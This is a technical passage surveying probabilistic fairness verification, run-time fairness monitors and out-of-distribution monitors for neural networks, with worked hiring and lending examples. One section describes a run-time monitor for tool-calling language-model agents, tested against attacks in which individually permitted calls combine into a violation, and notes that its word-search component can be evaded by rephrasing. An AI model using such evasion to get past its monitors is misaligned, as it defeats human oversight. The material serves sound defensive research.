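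Sampling makes it feasible to verify much larger functions. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VeriFair, which generates applicants from the population model, runs the function on them and counts the selections. It stops once the estimated ratio is far enough from the threshold that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most a chosen Δ. In a comparison with FairSquare on 39 problems, VeriFair with Δ = 10^−10 reached a verdict on every problem in under 200 seconds. FairSquare timed out on four and was slower on 30 of the 39.

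VeriFair only has to run the function, so it can handle complicated functions. Bastani and colleagues applied it to a network that recognises sketches of dogs, and used a second network to generate the sketches. The two networks had more than 16 million parameters in total. The specification required the classifier to recognise dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn inside it. VeriFair needed 28,000 sketches and about ten minutes to conclude that the classifier did not meet this requirement. The true ratio was about 0.59, and VeriFair took much longer when the threshold was close to that value. It ran for 84 hours with a threshold of 0.60, and still had no answer after 96 hours with a threshold of 0.59.

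Boetius and colleagues have since made proofs without sampling much faster. Their tool, PV, also adds up the probabilities of boxes, but it finds the boxes with the linear bounds and branch-and-bound search of ordinary neural-network provers rather than with an SMT solver. In less than a minute, it solves benchmark problems that FairSquare cannot solve in 15 minutes. Its bounds are certain, whereas VeriFair's verdicts have a small probability of error. However, PV must be able to calculate the probability of any box. It can do this for many standard distributions and for Bayesian networks, which describe how attributes depend on one another, but generally not for a neural network that generates sketches. VeriFair can use any population model that it can sample from.

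### A valid proof about the wrong population

The FairSquare benchmark shows how much a fairness verdict can depend on the population model. It pairs each of 13 classifiers with three such models, one that treats all attributes as independent and two Bayesian networks that include correlations between them. Bastani and colleagues found that all 13 classifiers are fair under the independent model, but seven are unfair under both Bayesian networks.

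A developer usually has one model of the population, fitted to whatever data are available. Suppose the specification requires the minority selection rate to be more than 0.9 times the majority rate. Under a model fitted to old applications, the function selects 46% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants, a ratio of 0.92, so the proof succeeds. Among the people who apply after deployment, the function selects 35% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The proof is still valid for the model, but the deployed function violates its specification.

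The share of minority applicants a hiring function selects can fall without any change to the function. Suppose it selects everyone with at least five years of experience, and the employer starts advertising at colleges with many minority students. More of the minority applicants are then recent graduates, so the share selected falls from 46% to 35%.

The model may also have been wrong from the start. If its minority applicants are based on 40 records, like the lender's smaller group, a rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points in either direction, so the true rate could plausibly be 35%. If earlier screening had kept weaker minority applicants out of the records, even a large sample would give too high a rate.

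A more precise check does not correct for a wrong population model. Distinguishing a ratio of 0.92 from a threshold of 0.9 with an error probability of 10^−10 takes roughly 180,000 simulated applicants per group. Because all of them are drawn from the model, the error probability covers only the chance of an unlucky sample.

Developers can easily obtain a population model by fitting one to the data, as Bastani and colleagues write, but the model then has the same gaps as the data. They also point out that VeriFair can use real applicants as they arrive, which makes it a run-time monitor. In their 2016 paper, Albarghouthi and colleagues imagined that a government agency might publish a population model based on census data and require organisations to assess their decision procedures against it. This would stop developers from choosing a convenient model. But the people who apply to one employer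 can differ a lot from the general population, so a function could pass the official test and still violate the rule in use.

### Proving it for a family of models

The developer can answer this objection by proving the property for a whole family of population models instead of a single one. If the family includes the real population, the guarantee holds in use. How much work the proof takes depends on the family.

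The simplest family of population models is a short list. The FairSquare benchmark has three such models, so each classifier needs three proofs, and only six of the 13 classifiers pass all three. The proofs do not cover any other population.

A developer who knows what is likely to change can vary that quantity. In the hiring example, the five-place gap in average college rank might grow. At a gap of nine places, the modified tree still satisfies the specification, with a ratio of just over 0.90, but at ten it fails. The ratio falls steadily as the gap widens, so a single proof for nine places covers every gap from zero to nine. This takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't protect against a change in another quantity, such as minority applicants starting to have less experience.

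The most cautious option is to allow any change up to a certain size. Let d be the share of each group's applicants who may differ from the model in any way at all. In the worst case, minority applicants whom the function would select give way to ones it rejects, while the opposite happens in the majority group. For the function with rates of 46% and 50%, the ratio could then fall to

(0.46 − d)/(0.50 + d).

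The lowest possible ratio stays above 0.9 only if d is below about 0.5%. The calculation uses only the two rates under the original model, so it needs no new prover, but the guarantee covers only a very small family of populations. Covering the fall in the minority selection rate from 46% to 35% requires d to be at least 11%. To guarantee a ratio above 0.9 at d = 11%, the function would have to select about 66% of minority applicants under the model while still selecting 50% of the others.

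Such a function would be unfair if the model were right. Albarghouthi and colleagues mention a stricter specification that also limits the ratio in the other direction. Under that specification, even a function that selects exactly half of each group can tolerate a d of only about 2.6%.

The family is less pessimistic if it limits how far applicants' attributes can move, as well as how many applicants can change. Zhang and Sun compare their training method with U-DIF, which guarantees individual fairness, rather than a ratio of selection rates, for every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the original. This distance measures how far people's attributes would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. U-DIF's accuracy was close to that of ordinary training on three datasets but around 12% lower on average on the other three.

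A guarantee of group fairness against arbitrary changes in the population is therefore realistic only if the changes are small. The developer in the example would do better to list specific changes, such as a larger share of recent graduates, and prove the property for each. With recent graduates on the list, the proof would have failed before deployment.

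## Monitoring decisions for violations

A monitor needs no population model because it counts decisions about the people who actually apply. If the hiring function's selection rate for minority applicants falls from 46% to 35%, the monitor's counts will reflect the fall. But the monitor has to wait for evidence, and showing that the function violates a rule about rates can take thousands of decisions.

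### Single inputs and sequences of actions

A monitor for a single-input rule such as f ≤ 1.9 doesn't need to remember earlier inputs or use statistics. Except for rounding errors, it never raises a false alarm and catches every violation among the inputs that arrive.

To check a rule about a sequence of actions, a monitor has to remember earlier actions. Such rules matter for agents built on language models, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that organises medical evacuations for an army. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo manifest and sends the aircraft across. Each call is permissible on its own, but the new manifest mentions ammunition,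 and an aircraft carrying ammunition may not display the medical marking. To detect the violation, a monitor has to combine the aircraft's position, the earlier grant of the marking and the wording of the manifest.

Their monitor has a component for each kind of evidence. One keeps a map of places and data stores and computes what can reach what. Another checks rules about the past, for example that a launch must follow a clearance within a set time. The third searches texts for listed words. Together they stopped all nine attacks in a test suite and allowed all nine legitimate missions. A simpler monitor that judged each call in isolation missed 67% of the attacks and interfered with 33% of the legitimate missions. Nine attacks are very few, and the researchers designed them against their own rules. However, the full monitor also missed no attacks and wrongly refused nothing in 400 randomised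 scenarios in each of two military settings. The word search is the weakest component because an attacker can evade it by rephrasing the text.

The checks took 5.2 microseconds per event on average, and 99% took no more than 13.3 microseconds. These figures exclude the language model's computing time and any network delays, which are usually far longer. Blocking calls after an alarm disrupts the agent more than the checks do. In a trial with a small language model, the monitor blocked an average of 4.6 calls per mission even when nobody was attacking the agent, so the agent had to find another way to proceed.

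### Pairs of decisions

A monitor for a pair property compares each new decision with all the stored ones, so after n decisions it has made n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky measured 0.015 seconds per update with 10,000 stored decisions and 0.6 seconds with a million. That delay is acceptable for most hiring or lending decisions, but if the time per update grows steadily to 0.6 seconds, the first million decisions take about three and a half days of computing in total. Faster code or parallel processors would reduce this time.

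The monitor can check some pair properties without a history, because it can construct the second input itself. To check that swapping the coordinates leaves f unchanged, it can run f on (0.2, 0.8) as soon as (0.8, 0.2) arrives and raise an alarm immediately if the outputs differ. With one extra call, it can also check whether changing only an applicant's gender would change the decision.

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky chose not to let their monitor run the function on invented inputs. It observes only real decisions, so it still depends on both members of a pair actually applying.

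### Rates and the @spec annotation

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky extended the idea of run-time assertions to rates. In their Python library, the developer writes the requirement directly above the function:

```
@spec(pr(r|s) / pr(r|¬s) > 0.9)
def select(x, s):
    ...
```

Here s is true for minority applicants, r is the function's decision, and pr(r|s) is the probability that the function selects a minority applicant. A specification can join several such conditions with "and" or "or". Specifications can also cover decisions other than hiring. One example requires a film recommender to suggest a film with a female lead to male users more than 20% of the time.

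The library intercepts every call to the function and does the following:

1. It runs the function and records the decision.
2. It updates a running sum for each probability in the specification, such as the number of minority applicants selected so far. Individual decisions need not stay in memory.
3. It divides each sum by the number of relevant decisions, n, to get an estimate, and calculates a margin of error ε.
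4. It puts the estimates and their margins into the specification and works out whether the result is true, false or undecided.
5. If the result is false with a confidence of at least κ, a threshold chosen by the developer, it stops the program and reports a violation.

The margin in step 3 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to be from the true value. For yes-or-no decisions it states that

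Pr[|estimate − true rate| ≥ ε] ≤ 2·e^(−2nε²).

If δ is the error probability that the developer accepts for this estimate, the margin is ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). To halve the margin, the monitor needs four times as many decisions.

Suppose the hiring function now selects 35% of minority applicants and 50% of the others, so the ratio is 0.70. With κ = 0.85, the monitor may be wrong with probability 0.15, which it can split into δ = 0.075 for each rate. For simplicity, assume the estimates equal the true rates. After 300 applicants from each group, ε is 0.074. The ratio could then be as low as 0.48 or as high as (0.35 + 0.074)/(0.50 − 0.074), about 0.995. This range includes 0.9, so the result is undecided. After 600 applicants from each group, ε is 0.052 and the highest possible ratio is 0.899, which is below 0.9, so the monitor raises an alarm.

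Margins and error probabilities add up as a specification combines more estimates, so longer formulas need more data. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this accumulation by estimating a whole expression at once. For a difference between two rates, the monitor pairs the first applicant from each group, then the second from each, and so on, and averages the differences within pairs. This narrows a 95% interval by about 8% for two rates, and by much more for long sums.

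### How many decisions an alarm takes

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky tested their library on a FairSquare benchmark classifier that predicts whether a person has a high income. They imagined an employer using the classifier to set salaries and drew people from the benchmark's population model. The specification required qualified women to receive a high salary at more than 0.9 times the rate for qualified men, with κ = 0.85.

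| Property | True value | Required | Decisions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of rates, original classifier | about 0.7 | above 0.9 | about 8,000 |
| Ratio of rates, classifier altered to favour men | about 0.6 | above 0.9 | about 3,800 |
| Probability that two similar people get different decisions | about 0.45 | below 0.05 | about 5,000 |

The two results for ratios fit the formula for ε. The original classifier misses the required ratio by 0.2 and the altered one by 0.3. If the number of decisions needed to detect a violation is proportional to the inverse square of this distance, detection should take 2.25 times as long for the original classifier as for the altered one. It took about 2.1 times as long.

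Like VeriFair, a monitor is very slow when the true value is close to the threshold. A prover needed only a handful of boxes to refute the rule that at most 5% of uniform inputs give f > 1.9. A monitor would need about 1.2 million inputs, even if it checked only once, at 95% confidence, because its margin must shrink to 0.125 percentage points, the amount by which the true share exceeds 5%.

The result for pairs looks slow, since 0.45 is nine times the permitted value. Two people counted as similar if their education levels differed by at most 2, so the monitor had to estimate how often a pair is both similar and treated differently, then divide by how often a pair is similar. Dividing one uncertain estimate by another widens the interval considerably. The library avoids this division for rates of single decisions by counting only the relevant people, but that method is not easy to extend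 to pairs. The version of Hoeffding's inequality for pairs is also weaker. Its exponent has 0.5 in place of 2, so it needs four times as many decisions for the same margin.

### Checking after every decision

The calculation for the hiring function reached an alarm after 1,200 decisions, far fewer than the 8,000 in the experiment. One reason is that the calculation treated each check as if it were the only one. A monitor checks after every decision, and each check brings another chance of a false alarm.

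Suppose a monitor calculates a 95% interval for some rate after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 decisions. The first 100 decisions make up only 1% of the first 10,000, so the intervals are almost independent. Each has up to a 5% chance of excluding the true rate. If the monitor keeps calculating intervals this way indefinitely, the chance that at least one is wrong approaches 100%. Henzinger and colleagues prove this for tosses of a fair coin.

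They distinguish two guarantees for a monitor that outputs an interval at every time t:

- Pointwise soundness: for every t, Pr[the interval at t contains the true value] ≥ 1 − δ.
- Uniform soundness: Pr[for every t, the interval at t contains the true value] ≥ 1 − δ.

Pointwise soundness is enough for a developer who decides in advance to check the interval once, for example at the end of the year. A monitor that stops the program at the first sign of a violation needs uniform soundness, because a single wrong interval can cause a false alarm.

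Albarghouthi and Vinitsky obtain a uniform guarantee by dividing the permitted error probability among all the checks. For example, the check at time t could receive 6δ/(π²t²), since these shares add up to δ. Henzinger and colleagues use a newer method that groups the checks into longer and longer periods and divides the error probability among the periods. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give its margin for a single unchanging rate:

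ε = √(1.1·(2·ln(π·ln(t)/√6) + ln(2/δ))/t).

The table compares the margins at 95% confidence, in percentage points.

| Decisions | Pointwise | Uniform, a share for each check | Uniform, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 | ±9.5 | ±9.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 | ±3.4 | ±3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.14 | ±0.40 | ±0.32 |

The newer method helps little at first. With either method, a monitor that checks constantly needs about five times as many decisions as a single planned check to reach the same margin. For the hiring function, the newer method would raise an alarm after about 3,160 applicants from each group, compared with 600 for a single check. Raising the confidence κ from 85% to 99% adds far fewer, bringing the number to about 4,260, so a developer who can wait that long has little reason to accept a 15% risk of a false alarm.

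### When the inputs are not independent

These margins assume that the inputs are independent and that their distribution never changes. Henzinger and colleagues replace independence with the weaker assumption that the sequence of events is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next event depend only on the current state. If the monitor can observe the state, it is enough that these probabilities stay fixed and that the system keeps returning to every state.

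If part of the state is hidden, such as the applicants' credit scores, monitoring also requires the system to have settled into its long-run behaviour without cycling through its states in a fixed rhythm. The developer must know an upper limit on the system's mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. Cano and colleagues illustrate why with two coins, one that comes up heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. If somebody tosses the same coin for a long time and rarely switches, half the tosses are heads in the long run, but a monitor designed for independent tosses would soon report a strong bias with high confidence.

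The monitors for hidden states are fast. In a simulated lending system, they took an average of 47 microseconds per update for the difference between two groups' approval rates, and 18 microseconds for a simpler measure. The slowest single updates took 0.2 and 3.2 seconds. The experiments covered only the pointwise version, but the uniform version differs only in the formula for the margin.

However, they need an enormous amount of data. The available upper bound on the lending system's mixing time was so loose that after 700 million observations the interval still included every possible value. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 4 billion observations for the simpler measure and about a trillion for the difference in approval rates. No lender will process that many applications, so the method is useful only where a much tighter bound is available.

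No monitor can estimate future rates without some assumption about how the system changes. Cano and colleagues point out that a function that has produced only rejections so far may produce only acceptances from now on. However, the monitor can calculate the rate among past decisions exactly. If the rule concerns the people an employer hired this year, rather than the function's underlying tendency, no confidence interval is necessary.

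The decisions themselves may change the population. A bank that lends to people who cannot repay lowers their credit scores, and so the average score of their group. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for such cases. The developer must specify how each event changes the average. For example, if a repayment raises one person's score by a point, it raises the average of a group of N people by 1/N.

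Albarghouthi and Vinitsky suggest handling gradual change more simply, by discarding old decisions. This limits the monitor's precision. If it keeps only the last 1,000 decisions for a group, even the pointwise margin never falls below 4.3 percentage points.

### FairMon on court and moderation records

FairMon, the monitoring tool that Baumeister and colleagues presented in 2026, can calculate rates over all past decisions or over a recent period. The developer writes down the condition for an alarm. The rule that two groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points takes one line:

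```
trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > 0.1
```

Here a is true for accepted applicants and g is true for members of one group. The tool also plots the rates as they change and marks each alarm in red.

FairMon compares the estimates directly with the threshold and doesn't calculate a confidence interval. To prevent false alarms at the start, the developer can smooth each estimate by choosing a prior p, which is a guess at the rate, and a weight k:

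estimate = (number accepted + p·k)/(number of applicants + k).

The effect is the same as if k earlier applicants had been accepted at rate p. With p = 0.5 and k = 24, if the first applicant is rejected, the estimated acceptance rate is 48% instead of 0%.

*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) tried these values in a simulated hiring process. When the company accepted 50% of both men and women, the monitor raised no alarm. When it accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, the monitor raised alarms continuously from about the 85th time step. Another test simulated 2,000 rounds of university applications with an algorithm designed to equalise acceptance rates. With a weight of 54 and a threshold of 0.085, the monitor still raised 1,031 alarms. The developer has to find suitable values by simulation. Smoothing also provides no stated error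 probability, so an alarm from such a monitor, though a good reason to investigate, is weaker evidence than one based on a confidence interval.

The same researchers replayed real records from COMPAS, a tool that US judges consult to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had examined the tool's scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it found that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Baumeister and colleagues fed the records to their monitor in chronological order, with a threshold of 10 percentage points. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so the monitor could count a defendant as not having reoffended only after two years. Once those outcomes began to arrive, the monitor detected the difference in less than a month. Part of the specification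 took 30 lines in 2025, and FairMon's new operators reduced it to 13.

Baumeister and colleagues also connected FairMon to a public database of content moderation decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their decisions there and state whether each was automated. In the Google Play Store's records for December 2025, the automated share stayed above 90% for Italian and English content. For German content it often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, perhaps because fewer German-speaking moderators were working. The records show unequal treatment of languages but not which decisions were wrong.

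Retrieving the records can take much longer than checking them. Instagram reports about 5.5 million decisions per day, and downloading one day's records took almost two hours. When FairMon requested only the 380,000 that the specification needed, the download took eight minutes.

### What silence means

If a monitor for a single-input rule has checked n inputs without an alarm, the developer can calculate an upper bound on p, the probability that an input violates the rule. As in the earlier example with 50 inputs, the probability of no violation in n independent inputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 20 is about 3.

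After 50 inputs without a violation of f ≤ 1.9, the exact bound on the violation rate is 5.8%, consistent with the true rate of 5.125%. The bound falls to 0.3% after 1,000 inputs without an alarm and to 0.0003% after a million.

Repeated checking does not weaken this bound, because the bound is wrong only if the monitor reports no violations for more than about 3/p inputs. The probability of that is at most 5%, however often the developer checks.

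The bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution. It no longer holds if, for example, every input so far had x1 ≤ 0.5 and larger values start to arrive.

For a pair property, the developer should use the number of non-overlapping pairs in the formula, because pairs that share an applicant are not independent. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, but only 500 non-overlapping ones. The 95% bound on the probability that a random pair violates the property is therefore about 3/500, or 0.6%. This result may still be weak if few pairs are similar enough for the property to apply.

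The @spec library stops the program only when a specification is false with enough confidence, so the absence of an alarm from a rate monitor can mean either that the specification is probably true or that the result is undecided. The hiring function that selects 46% of minority applicants and 50% of the others meets the required ratio of 0.9, but with κ = 0.85 and the newer uniform margins, a monitor would need about 350,000 applicants from each group to confirm this. A developer should therefore record the interval as well as the alarms.

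### Harm before the alarm

By the time a rate monitor raises an alarm, the function has already made many of the decisions that the rule was meant to prevent. The developer can estimate the shortfall in advance. If the function selects 50% of majority applicants, the required ratio of 0.9 means it must select at least 45% of minority applicants. A function that selects 35% falls short by 10 people per 100 minority applicants. If the alarm comes after 3,160 minority applicants, about 316 fewer of them have been selected than the rule requires.

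A smaller violation can do more harm before the monitor detects it. If the function selects 40% of minority applicants, it falls short by 5 people per 100, but the monitor needs about 13,150 applicants from each group before it raises the alarm. The shortfall by then is about 660 people. Halving the violation roughly quadruples the delay and so roughly doubles the total harm. The delay is longer when one group supplies few of the applicants.

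When outcomes arrive late, more harm can occur before a monitor raises an alarm. Baumeister and colleagues consider the two years without a verdict on COMPAS comparatively unimportant because courts use such tools for a long time. But judges may already have relied on the score of every defendant assessed in those two years, and a later alarm does not undo the resulting sentences.

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky suggest that developers watch the estimate and investigate once it has stabilised, even if the interval is still inconclusive. In the hiring example, a single planned check after 600 applicants from each group would limit the shortfall to about 60 people. If that check raises a false alarm, the employer loses the time it takes to investigate, which is probably less serious than wrongly rejecting another 250 applicants.

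## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can directly check a rule such as f ≤ 1.9, but it cannot directly check whether a car's camera system has found every pedestrian, because the pedestrians' true positions are not available while the car is driving. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four indirect ways to detect such errors. A monitor can compare the network's output with another sensor, with known facts such as the laws of motion, or with the outputs for earlier images. It can also examine the network's internal computation for signs that the input is unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Networks tend to perform worse on such inputs.

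A network's confidence does not reliably indicate whether an input resembles its training data. When Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 images of clothing to a network trained to recognise digits, it assigned at least 95% confidence to its answer for about 4,000 of them. They also note that engineers often define the conditions a system should handle only through the data they collected. In that case, a monitor can compare an input only with the training data.

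### Boxes around neuron values

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build a monitor for a trained classifier as follows:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and record the outputs of chosen neurons, usually in layers close to the final output. Keep only the inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each class, group similar recordings into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the smallest and largest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box.
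4. When a new input arrives, read off the same neurons. Raise an alarm if their values lie outside every box for the class that the network predicts.

The running example has two hidden neurons, so its boxes are rectangles. Suppose that f sets a robot's speed from two sensor readings, was trained on five records of a human operator's choices, and reproduces those choices exactly. Because f outputs a number rather than a class, one set of boxes is enough.

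| Training input (x1, x2) | First neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2) | Second neuron, ReLU(x1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A single box around these values runs from 0.3 to 0.8 for the first neuron and from 0 to 0.2 for the second. The input (0.98, 0.3) gives 1.28 and 0.68, which are outside the box, so the monitor raises an alarm. The input (0.3, 0.2) gives 0.5 and 0.1, which are inside the box.

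With two clusters, the first two records get one box and the last three get another. The first neuron then has to lie between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, and (0.3, 0.2) now raises an alarm too. Smaller boxes detect more unfamiliar inputs but also cause more false alarms, meaning alarms about kinds of input that the training data cover.

The monitor never raises an alarm on an input used to build the boxes. In experiments by Henzinger and colleagues, the check took less than a millisecond per input, even when the monitor covered several layers.

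### Patterns, tolerances and uncertain verdicts

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) presented an earlier monitor that stores only whether each neuron is active. Specifications later used the same kind of pattern as a precondition. In the running example, this is too coarse. The first neuron is active in all five records and the second in only some, so the monitor stores two patterns. Every input in the unit square except (0, 0) matches one of them, so even (0.98, 0.3) raises no alarm.

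In larger networks, by contrast, many harmless inputs produce a pattern that no training input did. Cheng and colleagues therefore let a few neurons differ from a stored pattern. They tested this on handwritten digits, using a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images.

| Neurons that may differ | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms on misclassified images | Share of all errors detected |
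|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

The last column can be calculated from the other figures. Allowing two neurons to differ makes an alarm three times as likely to indicate an error, but the monitor misses five out of six errors.

Storing the patterns can take a lot of memory, while a box needs only two numbers per neuron. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to build a pattern monitor for a layer of 84 neurons.

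A different kind of tolerance uses bound propagation, the technique that provers use. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020), the developer chooses a distance Δ and computes, for each training input, the range of values that each neuron can take if every input coordinate changes by up to Δ. The boxes then enclose these ranges instead of single values, so no input within Δ of a training input can raise an alarm. In the running example, Δ = 0.05 changes each neuron by at most 0.1, so the single box grows to 0.2–0.9 for the first neuron and 0–0.3 for the second. The input (0.54, 0.3), which gives neuron values of 0.84 and 0.24, no longer raises an alarm.

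Cheng tried this on a laboratory race track with a network that plans a vehicle's path from camera images. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images per second, that means a false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16, which is still far too often for a car that brakes at each alarm.

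*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) adds a second set of boxes around the training inputs that the network misclassifies. The monitor accepts an input that lies only in a box for correct decisions, returns "uncertain" if the input lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects it otherwise. Many uncertain verdicts mean that either the boxes are too large or the network does not separate the classes well.

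The "resolution" in the title is a measure of how coarse the boxes are. The developer draws one large box around all n recordings, divides each side into n equal parts and counts the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In an example with five recordings of two neurons, the smaller boxes touch 7 of the 25 cells. In Wu and colleagues' tests, monitors with large boxes raised very few false alarms but missed many of the inputs they should have rejected. Smaller boxes greatly reduced the misses.

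### Unfamiliar, wrong or in violation

An alarm from any of these monitors means that the input is unfamiliar. The output may still be correct, and it may still satisfy the function's specification. If the robot's speed limit is 0.9, for example, the specification is f ≤ 0.9, while the correct output is the speed that the operator would choose.

| Input | f | Operator's choice | Unfamiliar (outside the single box) | Wrong output | Violation of f ≤ 0.9 |
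|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | no | no |
| (0.35, 0.25) | 0.7 | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 1.0 | 1.0 | no | no | yes |

The box monitor raises an alarm only for the first input, which produces smaller neuron values than any training record, even though f happens to extrapolate correctly. It misses the problems with the other two inputs. In the second case, the operator would slow down for a person standing nearby, but neither sensor detects that person. The third input is a training record in which the operator was speeding, and f learned to do the same.

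Networks often give correct outputs for unfamiliar inputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. When they added heavy artificial fog, the network still gave the right answer for 71% of the images. A monitor that compared each image's brightness, saturation and two other properties with those of the training images rejected 94% of these correct answers.

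### Detection rates and running costs

Dario and colleagues also tested three monitors on 2,212 ordinary images, without added fog or noise. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them, under a strict standard that counts a poorly placed outline as an error. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the stated limits for a landing, another compared image properties, and the third used boxes around neuron values.

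| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected (% of all images) | Correct outputs rejected (% of all images) | Share of alarms with a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of the rejected outputs would be wrong, so the first two monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors. (The first is also meant to check the precondition under which the network is supposed to work.) The box monitor was clearly better, but it detected only a fifth of the errors. Together the three detected about half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

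The box monitor did badly on corrupted images. With medium noise added, the network was wrong on 60% of the images, and the monitor rejected wrong outputs on only 3.7%. The image-property monitor rejected every noisy image, including the 40% on which the network was right. A developer who expects camera faults should therefore not rely on neuron values alone.

Newer box monitors produce a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) counts how many neuron values lie outside the nearest box, or adds up how far outside they lie. If the network is unsure of the class, the method averages the scores across classes, weighted by the network's confidence in each. The table compares the version that adds up distances with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the network's confidence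 is low. It shows how many familiar images raise a false alarm when the threshold is set to detect 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar images | Very different images: confidence | Very different images: boxes | Similar images: confidence | Similar images: boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32% | 18% | 48% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59% | 43% | 55% | 57% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 35% | 22% | 55% | 57% |
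| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 51% | 23% | 66% | 68% |

Boxes are much better than confidence at detecting images from a very different source, such as textures or house numbers instead of CIFAR's small photographs. For photographs that resemble the training data but show other kinds of object, they do better only on CIFAR-10. On the larger datasets, detecting 95% of such photographs means raising false alarms on more than half of the familiar photographs.

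The method takes little computing time. For CIFAR-100, building the boxes took a minute, most of it spent running the network on the training images. Scoring a whole dataset afterwards added 0.8 seconds to the 4 seconds the network itself needed.

In *RangeAD*, Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) use a simpler score for tables of records, such as a lender's. They count the neurons whose values lie outside their usual ranges. They tested this method on 12 datasets against 18 other detectors. With the least accurate of their three networks, it scored an anomalous record above a normal one 79% of the time on average, compared with 76% for the best competitor. Scoring took about 2 milliseconds, excluding the network's own computation, compared with 3.7 for the fastest competitor. These results are good for a method that needs so little computation, but a monitor that ranks about a fifth of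 such pairs wrongly will either miss many anomalies or raise many false alarms.

### Rare groups and wrong labels

All these monitors treat whatever is common in the training data as normal. *FairOD* (2020) describes how this can lead outlier detectors in areas such as finance and security to flag members of minorities simply because they are statistically rare, even when minority membership is unrelated to fraud or crime.

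This effect is easy to estimate for box monitors. If a box encloses n independent recordings of a neuron, the next value from the same group falls outside it with probability 2/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest. Suppose the lender's two groups, with 20,000 and 40 records, each have their own box. For a single neuron, the probability is 0.01% in the larger group and 4.9% in the smaller one. If the monitor watches 50 neurons that vary independently, a new applicant triggers an alarm 0.5% of the time in the larger group and 92% of the time in the smaller one.

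The neurons of a real network are correlated, so the true difference would be smaller. But the shortage of data does affect real monitors. Henzinger and colleagues found that a collection of German traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, had too little data for their usual boxes, so they switched to coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%. Neither the runway test nor the image benchmarks break down false alarms by group, so a monitor could do well on both and still raise an alarm for almost every member of a small group.

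Making a monitor resistant to bad data can worsen this problem. Hinkamp and colleagues recommend ignoring each neuron's most extreme values if the training data may contain anomalies. In their tests on tabular data, they cut off 1% at each end. For the lender, that is about 200 records at each end, so all 40 records from the smaller group could fall outside a neuron's "normal" range.

The monitor gives no warning if a group is well represented in the training data but has the wrong labels. Suppose the lender's network learned from prejudiced labels to refuse qualified applicants from some group. When the developer builds the boxes, the network's refusals match the labels, so these records count as correctly classified and their neuron values go into the boxes for "refuse". A later qualified applicant from this group will probably produce similar values, so the network will refuse the application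 and the monitor will not flag the refusal.

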